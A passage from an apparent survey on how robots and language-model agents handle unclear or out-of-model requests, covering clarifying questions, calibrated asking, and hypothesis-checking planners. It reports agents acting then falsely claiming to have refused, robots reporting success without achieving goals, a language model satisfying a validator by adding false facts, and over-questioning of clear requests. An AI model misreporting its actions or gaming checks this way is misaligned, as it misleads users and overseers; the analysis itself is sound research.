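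The remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, are the most dangerous because the agent acted and then claimed to have refused, so a user who reads the refusal has no reason to check for damage. Liu, Zhang and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. GPT-5.1 did it in about one in ten of the runs where the task involved changing something. In a related failure, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left the traveller without a flight.

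In the scenarios where the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. The models refused 63% of tasks where a mistake would change something, and 62% of tasks that asked only for information. An agent that weighed the harm of a mistake would be expected to show a larger gap.

These figures date from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Each model attempted each task once, so the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that better task-solving alone won't produce better restraint. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, newer models held back more reliably than older ones, by 13 and 22 points, so developers can improve restraint.

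A formally constrained agent has some protection against acting first and refusing later. A classical planner returns a plan only if it reaches the whole goal, so if its model contains no replacement flight, the agent never cancels the old one. This doesn't help if the model wrongly lists a seat as available. False claims of refusal are easier to prevent, because a program can report the agent's actions directly from the action log and leave the language model to explain the rest.

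## Asking a question whose answer the agent can use

When a nurse asks for the blue flask, the hospital robot could reply, "Can you tell me more about it?" She might answer that it is the one the night shift used. A colleague could use that answer, but the robot's model has no predicate for who used what, so the robot still can't pick a flask. Before asking a question, an agent should check that at least one likely answer would change what it does and that it could add that answer to its model.

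| Question | Example | What the answer becomes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Which listed thing does the person mean? | "Do you mean the flask in room 3 or the one in the kitchen?" | The name of an object in the goal |
| What does an unlisted word mean? | "What do you mean by warm?" | A new predicate, and often a new action |
| Does an assumed precondition or effect hold? | "Does the microwave work with the lid on the bowl?" | A yes or no for one entry in an action |

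The planner can immediately use answers to the questions about a listed flask and the microwave lid, provided that an engineer has entered the lid as a possible precondition. The question about "warm" is much harder, because even if the nurse explains that soup is warm at about 60 degrees, the robot still lacks the predicate, the heating action, a way to measure the temperature, and a rule for when soup cools. Without that rule, the planner would assume that the soup stays warm however long the trip takes.

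The robot can sometimes avoid needing a new symbol by asking which known object the person means. If its inventory lists three flasks, it can ask which one is blue. The nurse's answer gives it a goal such as at(flask2, room4), which it can reach without a predicate for colour. It will have to ask again when someone wants a blue tray.

### Teaching a robot a new word or action

A person can supply a missing action by describing it in terms the planner uses. Rehj Cantrell and colleagues demonstrated this in 2012 with a robot that learned the preconditions and effects of an unfamiliar action sequence from spoken instructions. The robot added them to its planner's model and planned with them immediately. A nurse could tell the hospital robot to heat soup by putting it in the microwave and pressing start, but this would help only if the robot could already press buttons.

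An unfamiliar word may be a synonym of one the agent already knows. The robot in *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (2019) checks for this before it creates a new concept. In the experiments, it identified "tall" as a synonym of "long", so the two words shared one concept. It found no synonym for "red" and created a new concept, which it could learn by asking the person about nearby objects and then apply to objects elsewhere. The synonym check saves a lot of teaching, but it can also merge words whose meanings differ. A robot that had merged "tall" and "long" might fetch a long box lying flat for someone who wanted a tall one.

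An agent may also fail to realise that it lacks a concept. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) distinguishes an agent that confidently gives something the wrong label from one whose set of hypotheses is incomplete. More evidence can correct a wrong label but can't lead the agent to a hypothesis outside its set. The paper's agent learns by trial and error and from an expert's messages. The two communicate in a formal language, so the agent doesn't have to translate sentences into symbols, whereas a hospital robot does.

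*SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2026) uses the logical content of ordinary sentences to help a robot learn unfamiliar concepts during a task. In the paper's example, a user tells a robot to put the two granny smith apples in a basket, but the robot has never come across the concept "granny smith". "The two granny smith apples" implies that there are exactly two, so once the user has pointed out both, the robot can conclude that every other fruit on the table is something else. One answer therefore gives the robot both positive and negative examples of the concept.

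Rubavicius and colleagues tested agents on simulated blocks and real fruit. They report that agents using this kind of analysis could revise false initial beliefs during the conversation. The robot only had to learn to recognise the apples to do the task, because it already knew how to pick things up and put them down.

### Ranking questions by expected value

When several questions have usable answers, the agent can compare how much each would improve its decision. The value of a question is

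Σ P(a) V(a) − V₀ − c,

where the sum runs over the possible answers, P(a) is the probability of answer a, V(a) is the expected result of the best action after that answer, V₀ is the expected result of the best action without asking, and c is the cost of the question. A question has no positive value if the agent would do the same thing after every answer.

Suppose the three flasks have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the one the nurse wants. Bringing the right flask is worth 10, and bringing a wrong one is worth 0. If the robot doesn't ask, it should bring the first flask, which gives an expected value of 5.

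The robot could ask "Is it the first flask?" for a penalty of 1. Half the time the answer is yes, and the robot gets 10. Otherwise, the second flask's probability rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so bringing it is worth 6. The expected result, before the penalty, is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Asking the nurse to come and look at all three flasks would identify the right one and raise the result to 10, but the penalty would be 4.

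| Question | Expected result | Gain over 5 | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it the first flask?" | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "Is it the second flask?" | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "Is it the third flask?" | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "Come and show me which one" | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The easier question, about the first flask, is better, 2 against 1, even though the answer can leave the robot unsure. Asking about the second flask is equally good if the robot can ask only once. If it can ask twice, it should start with the first flask, because a yes is more likely and would end the conversation.

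A second question is worthwhile here. After a no, another yes/no question raises the expected result from 6 to 10, minus 1 for asking. The robot needs the second question only half the time, so the average deduction for asking is 1.5 and the net value of the two-question plan is 3.5. An agent that looks only one question ahead would miss this, and might choose one question with a large deduction where two with small deductions would do.

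The ranking also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong flask scores −50, the robot should refuse if the answer is no, because a 60% chance of being right is too low. The single yes/no question is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, while asking the nurse to come and look, which settles the matter, is worth 10 − 4 = 6. The robot should therefore ask the nurse to look when the contents are dangerous and it can ask only once.

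### Goalie

Asking about preconditions and effects can take far more questions, because a model may contain thousands of doubtful entries. *Planning, Acting, and Learning in Incomplete Domains* (Weber, 2012) describes Goalie, an agent that asks only about entries that could make its current plan fail. An engineer marks some preconditions and effects as certain and others as possible. Goalie's planner then makes a plan that might work and derives a formula for every way it could fail.

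Suppose the hospital robot now has actions for putting soup in a microwave, heating it and taking it out. A nurse has set the timer, which heating requires, and the bowl has a lid that the robot can't remove. The engineer is unsure about five things:

- f₁: heating requires the lid to be off.
- f₂: putting the soup in resets the timer.
- f₃: heating makes the bowl hot.
- f₄: the robot can grasp only cool bowls.
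- f₅: heating turns on a light.

The plan fails if

f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ (f₃ ∧ f₄).

The lid or the timer alone could make the plan fail. A hot bowl matters only if the robot can't grasp one. The light doesn't appear in the formula, so Goalie would never ask about it. One of Weber's examples has the same structure, with five doubtful entries, four of which matter.

To choose among the remaining questions, Goalie can score the entries they ask about. An entry gets 1/k² points for each combination of k entries that includes it and would cause a failure. Here f₁ and f₂ score 1, while f₃ and f₄ score 1/4, so Goalie asks about the lid or the timer first. A yes to either means the plan is certain to fail, so Goalie makes a new plan without asking more about the old one. If both answers are no, it asks whether heating makes the bowl hot, and another no proves that the plan will work. Goalie continues asking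 and replanning until it has a plan proven to work.

Weber tested this on four simulated domains: chemical reactions in cells, a grid with bridges, a modular printer and a trading game. The table gives the results when each action had a 50% chance of receiving doubtful entries.

| Domain | No questions: solved | Ranked questions: solved | Average number asked | Every question: solved | Average number asked |
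|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 80 | 141 | 5.0 | 180 | 75.8 |
| Bridges | 199 | 226 | 8.9 | 251 | 114.1 |
| Printer | 6 | 121 | 6.0 | 151 | 75.3 |
| Trading | 179 | 227 | 9.5 | 239 | 205.7 |

Asking ranked questions worked much better than trial and error, and took over 90% fewer questions than asking about everything. But asking about everything solved at least as many problems in all 16 settings of the experiment, although the thesis's abstract reports higher success rates for targeted questions. The simulated expert, unlike a nurse, answered instantly and never got tired. An agent that has to call a nurse therefore has good reason to be selective, while one that can look up the answers in a manual should perhaps read the whole manual.

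A second rule ranked questions by how much uncertainty about the plan's success an answer would leave. It led to roughly the same number of questions but took much longer. To evaluate an answer, Goalie often had to work out what it would plan next. Using simplified plans for this step made it between 5 and 55 times faster, with almost no change in the number of questions.

Goalie can ask only about possibilities that someone has listed, so finding questions about side effects, such as waking a patient, requires other methods.

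### KnowNo's calibrated options

Many robots have no formal model from which to derive a failure formula, because a language model writes their plans. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave such robots a rule for when to ask. Their method, KnowNo, has four steps:

1. The language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here".
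2. The language model assigns a probability to each letter.
3. The program keeps the options whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into sets with a known error rate. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example situations and marked the right option in each. An example's score is 1 minus the probability that the language model gave to the right option. For an error rate of 15%, the basic method sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 341st (401 × 0.85, rounded up). The program then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 minus that score. For a new situation of the same kind, the resulting set contains the right option at least 85% of the time. The researchers made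 the threshold somewhat stricter to be 99% sure that the guarantee held with the particular examples they had collected.

If q were 0.75, the hospital robot would keep the flasks with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and drop the one with 0.2. It would ask the nurse to choose between those two. If she wanted the third, she would have to stop the robot, a case the error rate allows for.

The guarantee holds however good or bad the language model is. With GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E for no good reason, KnowNo still met its 85% target by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2. But the guarantee requires that new situations resemble the examples, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of the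 tasks, compared with 51% without help.

Out-of-model requests may violate two of these conditions. A new kind of request may not resemble any of the calibration examples, in which case the 85% no longer applies. Option E still lets the robot recognise that none of its four ideas fits, and the person can then name the right action, but the robot may be unable to carry it out, as with heating the soup.

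KnowNo can also be tiring to work with. Ren and colleagues report that it reduced the amount of help by 10–24% compared with other methods, but when a robot arm used it to sort food according to someone's partly unknown preferences, with a target of 75%, it asked for help in 92% of the trials. A simpler method with about the same rate of correct plans asked in all of them.

Later researchers have used the calibrated sets in other ways. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses them when fine-tuning the planning language model. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies them to a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. The model chooses among descriptions of the outcomes of a robot's candidate actions, with "none" as an option. The language models that Ren and colleagues used are long out of date, and a stronger one should need less help to reach the same target.

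### Whether language models ask without being told to

A language model may recognise that a request is unclear and still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. When the same models were asked to answer the questions, even those that sought clarification most often did so in only about 5% of cases. They sought it even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

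The models were instructed to answer, which probably explains part of the gap. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, and a wrong trivia answer does less harm than a wrong delivery. Still, the result suggests that the hospital robot's language model should check whether a request is ambiguous as a separate step before writing a goal.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) told eleven coding agents to ask about anything unclear and not to guess. They wrote three unclear versions of each of 750 programming problems, one by removing the goal, one by removing a constraint and one by replacing a precise term with a vague one. This gave 2,250 tasks. A program played the user, answering relevant questions from a script and giving a stock reply to all others.

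| Model | Missing details obtained (%) | Average turn in which the agent obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Coder | 95.1 | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0 | 1.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 79.6 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3 | 2.40 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 38.5 | 1.60 |

CodeLlama's average of 1.60 looks efficient only because it leaves out the details the model never obtained.

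Li and colleagues describe three ways agents failed, and a robot could fail in the same ways. In "assumptive generation", the agent overlooks the ambiguity and acts on the most likely reading. In "generic querying", it notices a problem but asks something like "Can you provide more details?", which doesn't tell the user what is missing. In "hallucinated constraints", it makes up the missing detail, for instance by saying it will assume the data is sorted.

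One task was to "organize" a list by its id numbers. GPT-5-Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked how the items were structured and took three turns to get to the order. CodeLlama sorted the list in ascending order without asking. GPT-5-Coder's question works well because it translates the request into a term the program can use, and the user only has to confirm the translation. The hospital robot could do the same by asking, "By 'get rid of the tray', do you mean take it to the kitchen?"

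The results for robots are worse, at least with ordinary instructions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some refer to an object that isn't there or fit several objects equally well. Others are physically impossible, contradict themselves or ask for something the robot can't sense, such as whether an orange smells bad. The model passed if it either asked a question or declined.

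Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the six main models, holding back in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, held back in 16.5% and Qwen 3.5 27B in 9.2%. Across the six, the rate was 41.3% when the object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects matched. In the cases with several matches, asking which object the person meant would have been enough, and the agent could have used any answer. GPT-5.4's most common failure, with 964 cases, was picking one of the plausible targets without asking. Giving GPT-5.4 models more time to reason made them hold back less often.

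Some of the failures are debatable. In 287 cases, GPT-5.4 proposed searching for an object it couldn't see and then continuing with the task. Yeke and colleagues count this as a mistake, but a mobile robot that can search a kitchen safely may be right to look before asking anyone.

When Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy on when to hold back, the rate at which the models held back on a sample of 1,000 tasks rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding examples as well raised the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%. The models could evidently detect most of these problems but went ahead by default. However, every task in the benchmark called for holding back, so a model that always held back would score 100%, and the results don't measure how many reasonable requests the new instructions would have blocked.

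### The cost of too many questions

ClarEval has the same gap, since all its tasks are unclear. When researchers included clear cases, models often treated them as unclear. Most of Su and Cardie's models were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, particularly without the Wikipedia passages. Most models in ClosureBench requested unnecessary information.

Unneeded questions add up quickly because most requests are clear. If a ward makes 100 requests a day and ten are unclear, a robot that questions nine of those ten and half of the clear ones will ask 54 questions, 45 of them needless. The nurses may soon start answering without listening, which would make their answers to the nine useful questions less reliable. If the robot questioned only 5% of the clear requests, it would ask 13 or 14 questions a day, about two thirds of them useful. Designers should therefore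 test a robot on clear requests as well as unclear ones.

How an agent spreads its questions across turns also matters. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-5-Coder tends to combine several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asks one, waits for the answer and only then asks another. They propose a score that gives a detail obtained in turn t a value of 1/log₂(t + 1), which is 1 for the first turn, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder both obtained about 64% of the missing details, but Qwen3-Coder needed fewer turns, so it scores 0.46 and Qwen2.5-Coder scores 0.37. The discount is an assumption about how much users dislike extra turns, and the right discount will vary with the setting.

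For the three flasks, two short questions were the best choice because each carried a penalty of only 1. That is plausible while the nurse is standing next to the robot. If each question requires a separate call that takes her away from a patient, the penalty might be 3. The two questions would then carry a total penalty of 4.5 on average, so it would be better to ask her once to come and point out the flask, which carries a penalty of 4.

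## Adding missing objects, properties and actions

The hospital robot may not need to ask anyone about the blue flask if it can search for it. But to plan the search, it needs a symbol for a flask that nobody has confirmed exists. It has to add the flask to its domain model as a guess, plan with that guess, and correct the model if the guess is wrong.

How hard it is to extend the domain model depends on what is missing. A new object is the easiest to add, because the robot can already carry any item and flask1 would be one more item. A new property needs a predicate and some way for the robot to observe it. A new effect needs an action that produces it. New actions are the hardest to add, since writing a `heat` action in PDDL doesn't give the robot a way to heat anything.

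### Searching for objects nobody has listed

Suppose a nurse asks for every blue flask to go to room 4, and an engineer has added the predicates flask and blue. A translator might write the goal as

∀x (flask(x) ∧ blue(x) → at(x, room4)).

Suppose a nurse asks a robot to bring every blue flask, but the inventory lists no flasks. Under the closed-world assumption, the goal is already true, so the planner returns an empty plan and the robot reports success without searching. If the nurse asks for just one blue flask, the planner finds no listed object that qualifies and reports that there is no plan, and again the robot doesn't search.

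Kartik Talamadupula and colleagues addressed this in 2010 with open-world quantified goals. Their example was a search-and-rescue robot that had to report wounded people without knowing how many there were. Such a goal specifies what to look for, where to look, and what to do about each one the robot finds. For the nurse's request, the goal would be to look in each room and bring any blue flask found there to room 4. The planner assumes that a search will succeed, and replans if room 3 turns out to be empty. A goal can also have a reward, so the planner can skip a search that would take too long.

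Later planners included the assumption as a step in the plan. Ding and colleagues mention a 2017 system by Marc Hanheide and colleagues that used "assumptive actions". One such action might be to assume that there is a flask in room 3, and a later step would send the robot there to check. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues had a robot add new kinds of objects from an outside knowledge base. This method works only for objects the knowledge base covers, which is one reason researchers turned to language models.

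### Properties and effects from a language model

COWP, the system that Ding and colleagues tested on their dining situations in 2023, uses GPT-3 to decide whether a situation spoils the plan. If the robot is about to fill a cup and the cup is dirty, COWP proceeds as follows:

1. Ask the language model whether it is suitable to fill a cup with water if the cup is dirty.
2. If the answer is no, add `(not (is_dirty ?c))` to the preconditions of the fill action, record that this cup is dirty, and plan again.
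3. If there is no plan, ask about other available objects, for example whether it is suitable to fill a bowl with water.
4. If the answer is yes, extend the fill action to bowls and plan again. If several objects would work, ask which one suits the task best.

If it runs out of objects to try, COWP reports that there is no solution.

In simulation, COWP completed 67.8% of the tasks, compared with 44.3% for a planner with a fixed model. It handled 36.9% of the situations that arose, while the best of the other methods handled 30.1%. COWP did best at setting the table, where the robot can easily replace a missing fork. It did badly with power cuts and dry taps, which can't be fixed by using a different object. COWP received each situation as a sentence, so the experiment didn't test whether a robot would notice that a cup was dirty.

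*Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model only after an action has failed. In its example, a robot has to heat milk from a bottle that isn't microwave-safe. The pouring action lacks the precondition that its target can hold liquid, so the planner has the robot pour the milk onto a sandwich.

GPT-4 receives a description of the mess and lists possible causes. For the first cause, it writes a precondition in words, such as "The target of the pouring action must be a container," and checks whether the existing predicates can express it. If they can't, the program adds a predicate, such as `is-container`, looks up its value for every object and plans again. When no listed object qualifies, GPT-4 picks another from the surroundings, in this case a cup. The program tries the next cause if the same error recurs and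 starts a new list if a new error appears.

The researchers made nine test cases by removing one or two preconditions from kitchen models, and ran each case five times in simulation. The robot completed the task in 42 of the 45 runs. All three failures involved heating milk. GPT-4 had written a correct precondition but then wrongly judged that the existing predicates could express it, so the procedure meant to fill the gap produced another forced fit.

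The success rate also depends on the simulation supplying the true value of any property on request, which wouldn't happen in a real kitchen. The robot learns about containers only after the milk has spilled onto the table. That may be acceptable for milk, but a hospital wouldn't want a robot to learn about medicines this way.

### Learning to get past a failed action

Neither of these systems can teach a robot a new physical skill. In *RAPid-Learn*, Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) tried to do this by combining a planner with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Their agent makes a pogo stick from wood and rubber in a grid world modelled on the video game Minecraft. The researchers then changed the rules so that, in one of the harder versions, the agent could get rubber only from a new kind of tree, and only after placing a tap in front of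 the tree.

The agent starts learning when an action doesn't have its expected effects. It gains 1,000 points for reaching a state from which the planner can finish the task. It loses 350 if it gets past the obstacle but has made the goal unreachable, for instance by using up materials. Every other step loses it 1 point. Two versions of the agent also try the failed action and any new actions more often than other actions, on the assumption that the solution involves them.

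In the rubber tree test, the fastest version of RAPid-Learn needed about 28,500 steps to learn the task and then succeeded 95% of the time. Two methods that adapted a previously trained agent never learned it. In the four other tests, the fastest version of RAPid-Learn needed between 1,300 and 4,400 steps, while the adapted agents needed at least 68,600.

RAPid-Learn attaches the learned behaviour to the failed action as a backup, so the agent still tries the old action first, fails, and then does what it has learned. Because the behaviour isn't a new PDDL action, the planner can't use it as a separate step in other plans. Goel and colleagues left converting it into a symbolic action for later work.

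The method also relies on attempts being quick and easy to reset. At five seconds a step, a real robot would take about 40 hours to complete 28,500 steps, and someone would have to replace the soup each time the robot spoiled it.

### HUME's loop

HUME, which Xiao and colleagues presented in July 2026, also has a language model propose additions. Unlike COWP, it marks them as hypotheses and plans ways to check them. The loop has six steps:

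1. Translate the request into a logical goal.
2. Compare the goal with the model and list the objects and predicates that are missing. The language model sorts the missing predicates into fixed attributes, such as blue, and effects of actions, such as warm.
3. Have the language model write hypotheses. Each one contains the PDDL to add, any other hypothesis it depends on, and the conditions under which the robot could check it.
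4. Add a verification action for each hypothesis, and raise the cost of handling any object that has an unconfirmed one.
5. Run the planner, which assumes that every check will confirm the guess.
6. Carry out the plan. If a check confirms a hypothesis, store it as a fact. If not, record that it was wrong, write new hypotheses and plan again.

The assumption in step 5 keeps planning fast because the planner doesn't have to prepare a branch for each possible result of every check. HUME leaves negative results out of the plan and deals with them when they occur.

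HUME checks a guessed object against what its object detectors have found. It checks attributes and effects by showing camera images to a vision-language model.

### Request C in HUME

"Bring the blue flask" mentions an object and a colour that the original hospital model lacks. The language model might guess that there is a flask in room 3 (h1) and that it is blue (h2). Adapted to the hospital files, with dots for the existing entries, the additions look like this:

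```
; domain file
(:types ... hypothesis - object)
(:constants flask1 - item
            h1 h2 - hypothesis)
(:predicates ...
             (flask ?i - item)
             (blue ?i - item)
             (related ?h - hypothesis ?i - item)
             (verified ?h - hypothesis))
(:action verify-h1
  :parameters (?b - robot ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?b ?r) (at flask1 ?r))
  :effect (verified h1))
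(:action verify-h2
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (verified h1) (holding flask1))
  :effect (verified h2))

; problem file, initial state
(flask flask1) (at flask1 room3) (related h1 flask1)
(blue flask1) (related h2 flask1)

; problem file, goal
(exists (?i - item)
  (and (flask ?i) (blue ?i) (at ?i room4)))
```

The robot can check h1 as soon as it is in room 3. It checks h2 while holding the flask in its gripper, because Xiao and colleagues found that their robot's camera could identify details reliably only at close range.

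In their implementation, an ordinary action costs 1, and an action on an object with an unconfirmed hypothesis costs 10. If each check costs 1, the cheapest plan costs 16. The robot drives to room 3 (1), confirms the flask (1), picks it up while its colour is unconfirmed (10), confirms the colour (1), drives through the corridor to room 4 (2) and puts the flask down (1). A plan without checks has two fewer steps but costs 23, because picking the flask up and putting it down each cost 10.

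If the flask turns out to be green, HUME marks h2 as false and asks the language model for another guess, such as a flask in the kitchen. The robot has only one gripper, so it must put the green flask down before it can pick up another. Similarly, in one of the researchers' trials, the robot was looking for a zero-sugar drink and took an ordinary can out of the refrigerator. It carried the can to the kitchen island and left it there when it found the right one.

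### Request D in HUME

"Warm the soup" is harder, because HUME assumes that the robot's list of actions is complete, so it can add an effect to an existing action but can't add a new action. If the robot can only move, pick and place, the language model could at best guess that one of these actions warms the soup, for example that placing the soup in the kitchen does, and a check would prove each such guess wrong.

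HUME can help if the robot already knows how to press buttons. Assume that engineers have added a microwave to the model, actions for loading and unloading it, and a `press` action whose only recorded effect is that someone has pressed the button. Assume also that the robot has a thermometer. The language model can then propose that pressing the button on this microwave warms whatever is inside (h3):

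```
(:action press
  :parameters (?b - robot ?a - appliance
               ?i - item ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?b ?r) (at ?a ?r)
                     (in ?i ?a) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (pressed ?a)
               (when (= ?a microwave1)      ; new: h3
                 (and (warm ?i) (related h3 ?i)))))

(:action verify-h3
  :parameters (?i - item)
  :precondition (and (related h3 ?i) (holding ?i))
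  :effect (verified h3))
```

The model also needs the predicate `warm` and the constants `h3` and `microwave1`. The `when` line is a conditional effect, which applies only if its condition holds.

If the goal is just `(warm soup)`, the planner can stop after the robot presses the button, because the soup is then warm in the model. The higher cost applies only to later actions on the soup, and this plan has none. The robot would report success without measuring the soup's temperature. HUME has an optional setting that adds the confirmation of every hypothesis to the goal. The goal would become `(and (warm soup) (verified h3))`, and the robot would have to take the soup out and measure it. That setting should probably be mandatory for requests like this one.

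### Six planners compared

Xiao and colleagues tested a language model and a classical PDDL planner. Each planned without hypotheses, with hypotheses it treated as facts, and with hypotheses it had to check. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the language model throughout.

The tests took place in three settings. In a simulated world of blocks, the robot had to find out which machines heat, wet or clean a block, and half the machines had no labels. In simulated homes, it had to find objects such as a wet teal cloth. In a real three-room home, a mobile robot with one arm did five tasks, including serving a heated chicken burger. The figures are success rates in percent.

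| Setting | Planner | No hypotheses | Treated as facts | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and machines | Language model | 28 | 36 | 69 |
| Blocks and machines | PDDL | 0 | 42 | 87 |
| Simulated homes | Language model | 31 | 49 | 57 |
| Simulated homes | PDDL | 0 | 65 | 82 |
| Real home | Language model | 27 | 27 | 87 |
| Real home | PDDL | 0 | 27 | 93 |

Without hypotheses, the PDDL planner never succeeded, because every goal required something its domain model lacked. The language model could still act on objects missing from the domain model, which was enough to reach the goal about 30% of the time.

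Checking helped most in the real home. The researchers had placed look-alikes there, such as three similar cans, only one of them zero-sugar, so first guesses were often wrong. The benefit would presumably be smaller in homes without look-alikes.

The choice of planner also mattered, at least in simulation. With checks, the PDDL planner succeeded in 82% of 120 trials in the simulated homes, compared with 57% for the language model. The language model tended to break rules, such as the rule against picking something up when the gripper is already full. In the real home, each method had only 15 trials, so the success rates of 93% and 87% differ by a single trial.

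These results measure the robot's planning but not its dexterity. In the real home, the researchers repeated any failed movement until it worked and put things back by hand if the robot dropped something. Planning took 7.6% of the total task time on average, so hypotheses added little delay.

### A microwave with unknown buttons

In a separate demonstration, a humanoid robot had to set a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds. Its model included the buttons for increasing and decreasing the time but didn't specify by how much. The language model guessed 10 seconds per press. In PDDL with numbers, such a guess looks like this:

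```
(when (time-defrost-mode ?m)
  (increase (defrost-time ?m) 10))
```

The robot pressed the button and compared the display before and after. The time had gone up by only 5 seconds. HUME changed the 10 to a 5, planned again and set the timer correctly.

If the robot had stored its first guess as a fact, it would have planned four presses to get from zero to 40 seconds. Every press would have worked and the plan would have been valid in the model, but the display would have shown 20, and the robot would have started the microwave with half the requested time.

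### Silent failures

This is a silent failure, in which the robot carries out its whole plan and reports success without achieving the goal. The table's middle column contains several. When the PDDL planner treated guesses as facts in the real home, it succeeded in four of 15 trials. In one kind of failure, the robot was asked to put away the remote control with a red button. It took the first remote it found, which had no red button, and put it in the cabinet.

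Methods that wait for an action to fail, such as Chen and colleagues' planner, can't catch mistakes that don't cause a failure. When a grasp fails, the robot can detect that something is wrong. But if it puts the wrong remote in the cabinet, it has no reason to reconsider, because the wrong remote fits as well as the right one.

The risk grows with the number of guesses in a plan. In another task, the robot had to throw away a bowl with a blue floral pattern and turn off the living room light. It needed to guess where the bowl was, whether that bowl had the pattern, where the light switch was and what the switch did. If each guess is 80% likely to be right and the guesses are independent, all four are right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A planner that has stored the guesses as facts treats the plan as certain to work.

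The error can also remain after the task ends. Once the model contains `(blue flask1)`, the robot will bring the same green flask to the next nurse who wants a blue one.

HUME doesn't completely rule out silent failures. If the language model leaves the conditions for a check empty, HUME accepts the hypothesis as true. An example in Xiao and colleagues' instructions to the language model does this with the hypothesis that a toaster toasts whatever is on it. That assumption is safe for a toaster, but doing the same for an unfamiliar machine would add untested effects to the domain model.

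A check can also give the wrong answer. The robot sometimes gripped a burger in a way that hid the label, and the vision-language model then misclassified fish as chicken. HUME stored the mistake as a confirmed fact. It would be safer to record how and when the robot confirmed each fact, so that an engineer can trace an error back to a bad photograph.

### SCOPE

*SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), published a month before HUME was presented, takes a different approach. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, writes the PDDL problem file from images and then the plan. A validator checks the plan against the file, and a household simulator then runs the plan. SCOPE uses the error messages from both to revise the plan and the file. It also records which predicates tend to be missing or wrong, and consults that record in later tasks.

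In the most demanding test, tasks began to require new kinds of actions partway through. In the VirtualHome simulator, SCOPE completed 87.6% of these tasks in simple scenes and 79.4% in complex scenes, while the best of the other methods completed 58.1% and 54.5%. When nothing changed, another method that used a classical planner did slightly better than SCOPE in the simple scenes, with 90.1% against 88.2%, so SCOPE's advantage comes from adapting to change.

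About 3.7% of the task-relevant predicates that SCOPE wrote for VirtualHome were wrong, compared with 14.0% when it had neither the feedback nor the record of past errors. Omissions were much more common. In the simple scenes, SCOPE's files contained only 65.5% of the task-relevant predicates, yet a classical planner could find a plan for 95.8% of the tasks. Finding a plan is therefore weak evidence that the model includes everything relevant to the task.

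Zhan and colleagues also tried using the validator without the simulator's feedback, which made the files less complete. They warn that revisions based on validation alone can widen the gap between the model and the world. For example, a language model can satisfy a validator by adding `(blue flask1)` to the file even if the flask isn't blue.

SCOPE corrects its model mainly after the validator or the simulator reports a problem. HUME plans checks even when nothing has gone wrong, so it is more likely to notice the green flask. The two success rates aren't comparable, because the systems did different tasks with different language models. SCOPE has run only in simulators, which report when an object is missing or out of reach. In a real kitchen, the robot would have to infer this from its sensors.

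### When these methods can work

HUME requires the request to name the missing concept. "Bring the blue flask" mentions the object and the colour. "Keep the soup warm until six" doesn't mention a thermos, so nothing in the goal would lead HUME to look for one. For the same reason, HUME would not detect the missing concept in Request E, the delivery that wakes a patient.

The robot must also be able to sense whether a hypothesis is true. A camera can confirm that a flask is blue but not that it is sterile. For "Bring a sterile flask", HUME would need a reliable label or a person to ask.

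HUME assumes that the robot's basic skills work. If the robot fails to press the microwave button properly and the soup stays cold, HUME may discard the correct hypothesis that the button heats things. Chen and colleagues' planner could make a similar mistake by attributing a failure to a missing precondition when the cause was a clumsy grasp.

HUME, RAPid-Learn and the planner by Chen and colleagues all assume that the task is possible, whereas COWP can report that there is no solution. HUME also assumes that the language model will find the right hypothesis within a limited number of attempts.

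Testing a guess can cause trouble. In the task with the living room light, the robot faced two switches and first pressed the wrong one, which controlled the lights in the kitchen and meeting room. Xiao and colleagues also mention a robot that goes through an unfamiliar door to check a guess and can't open it from the other side.

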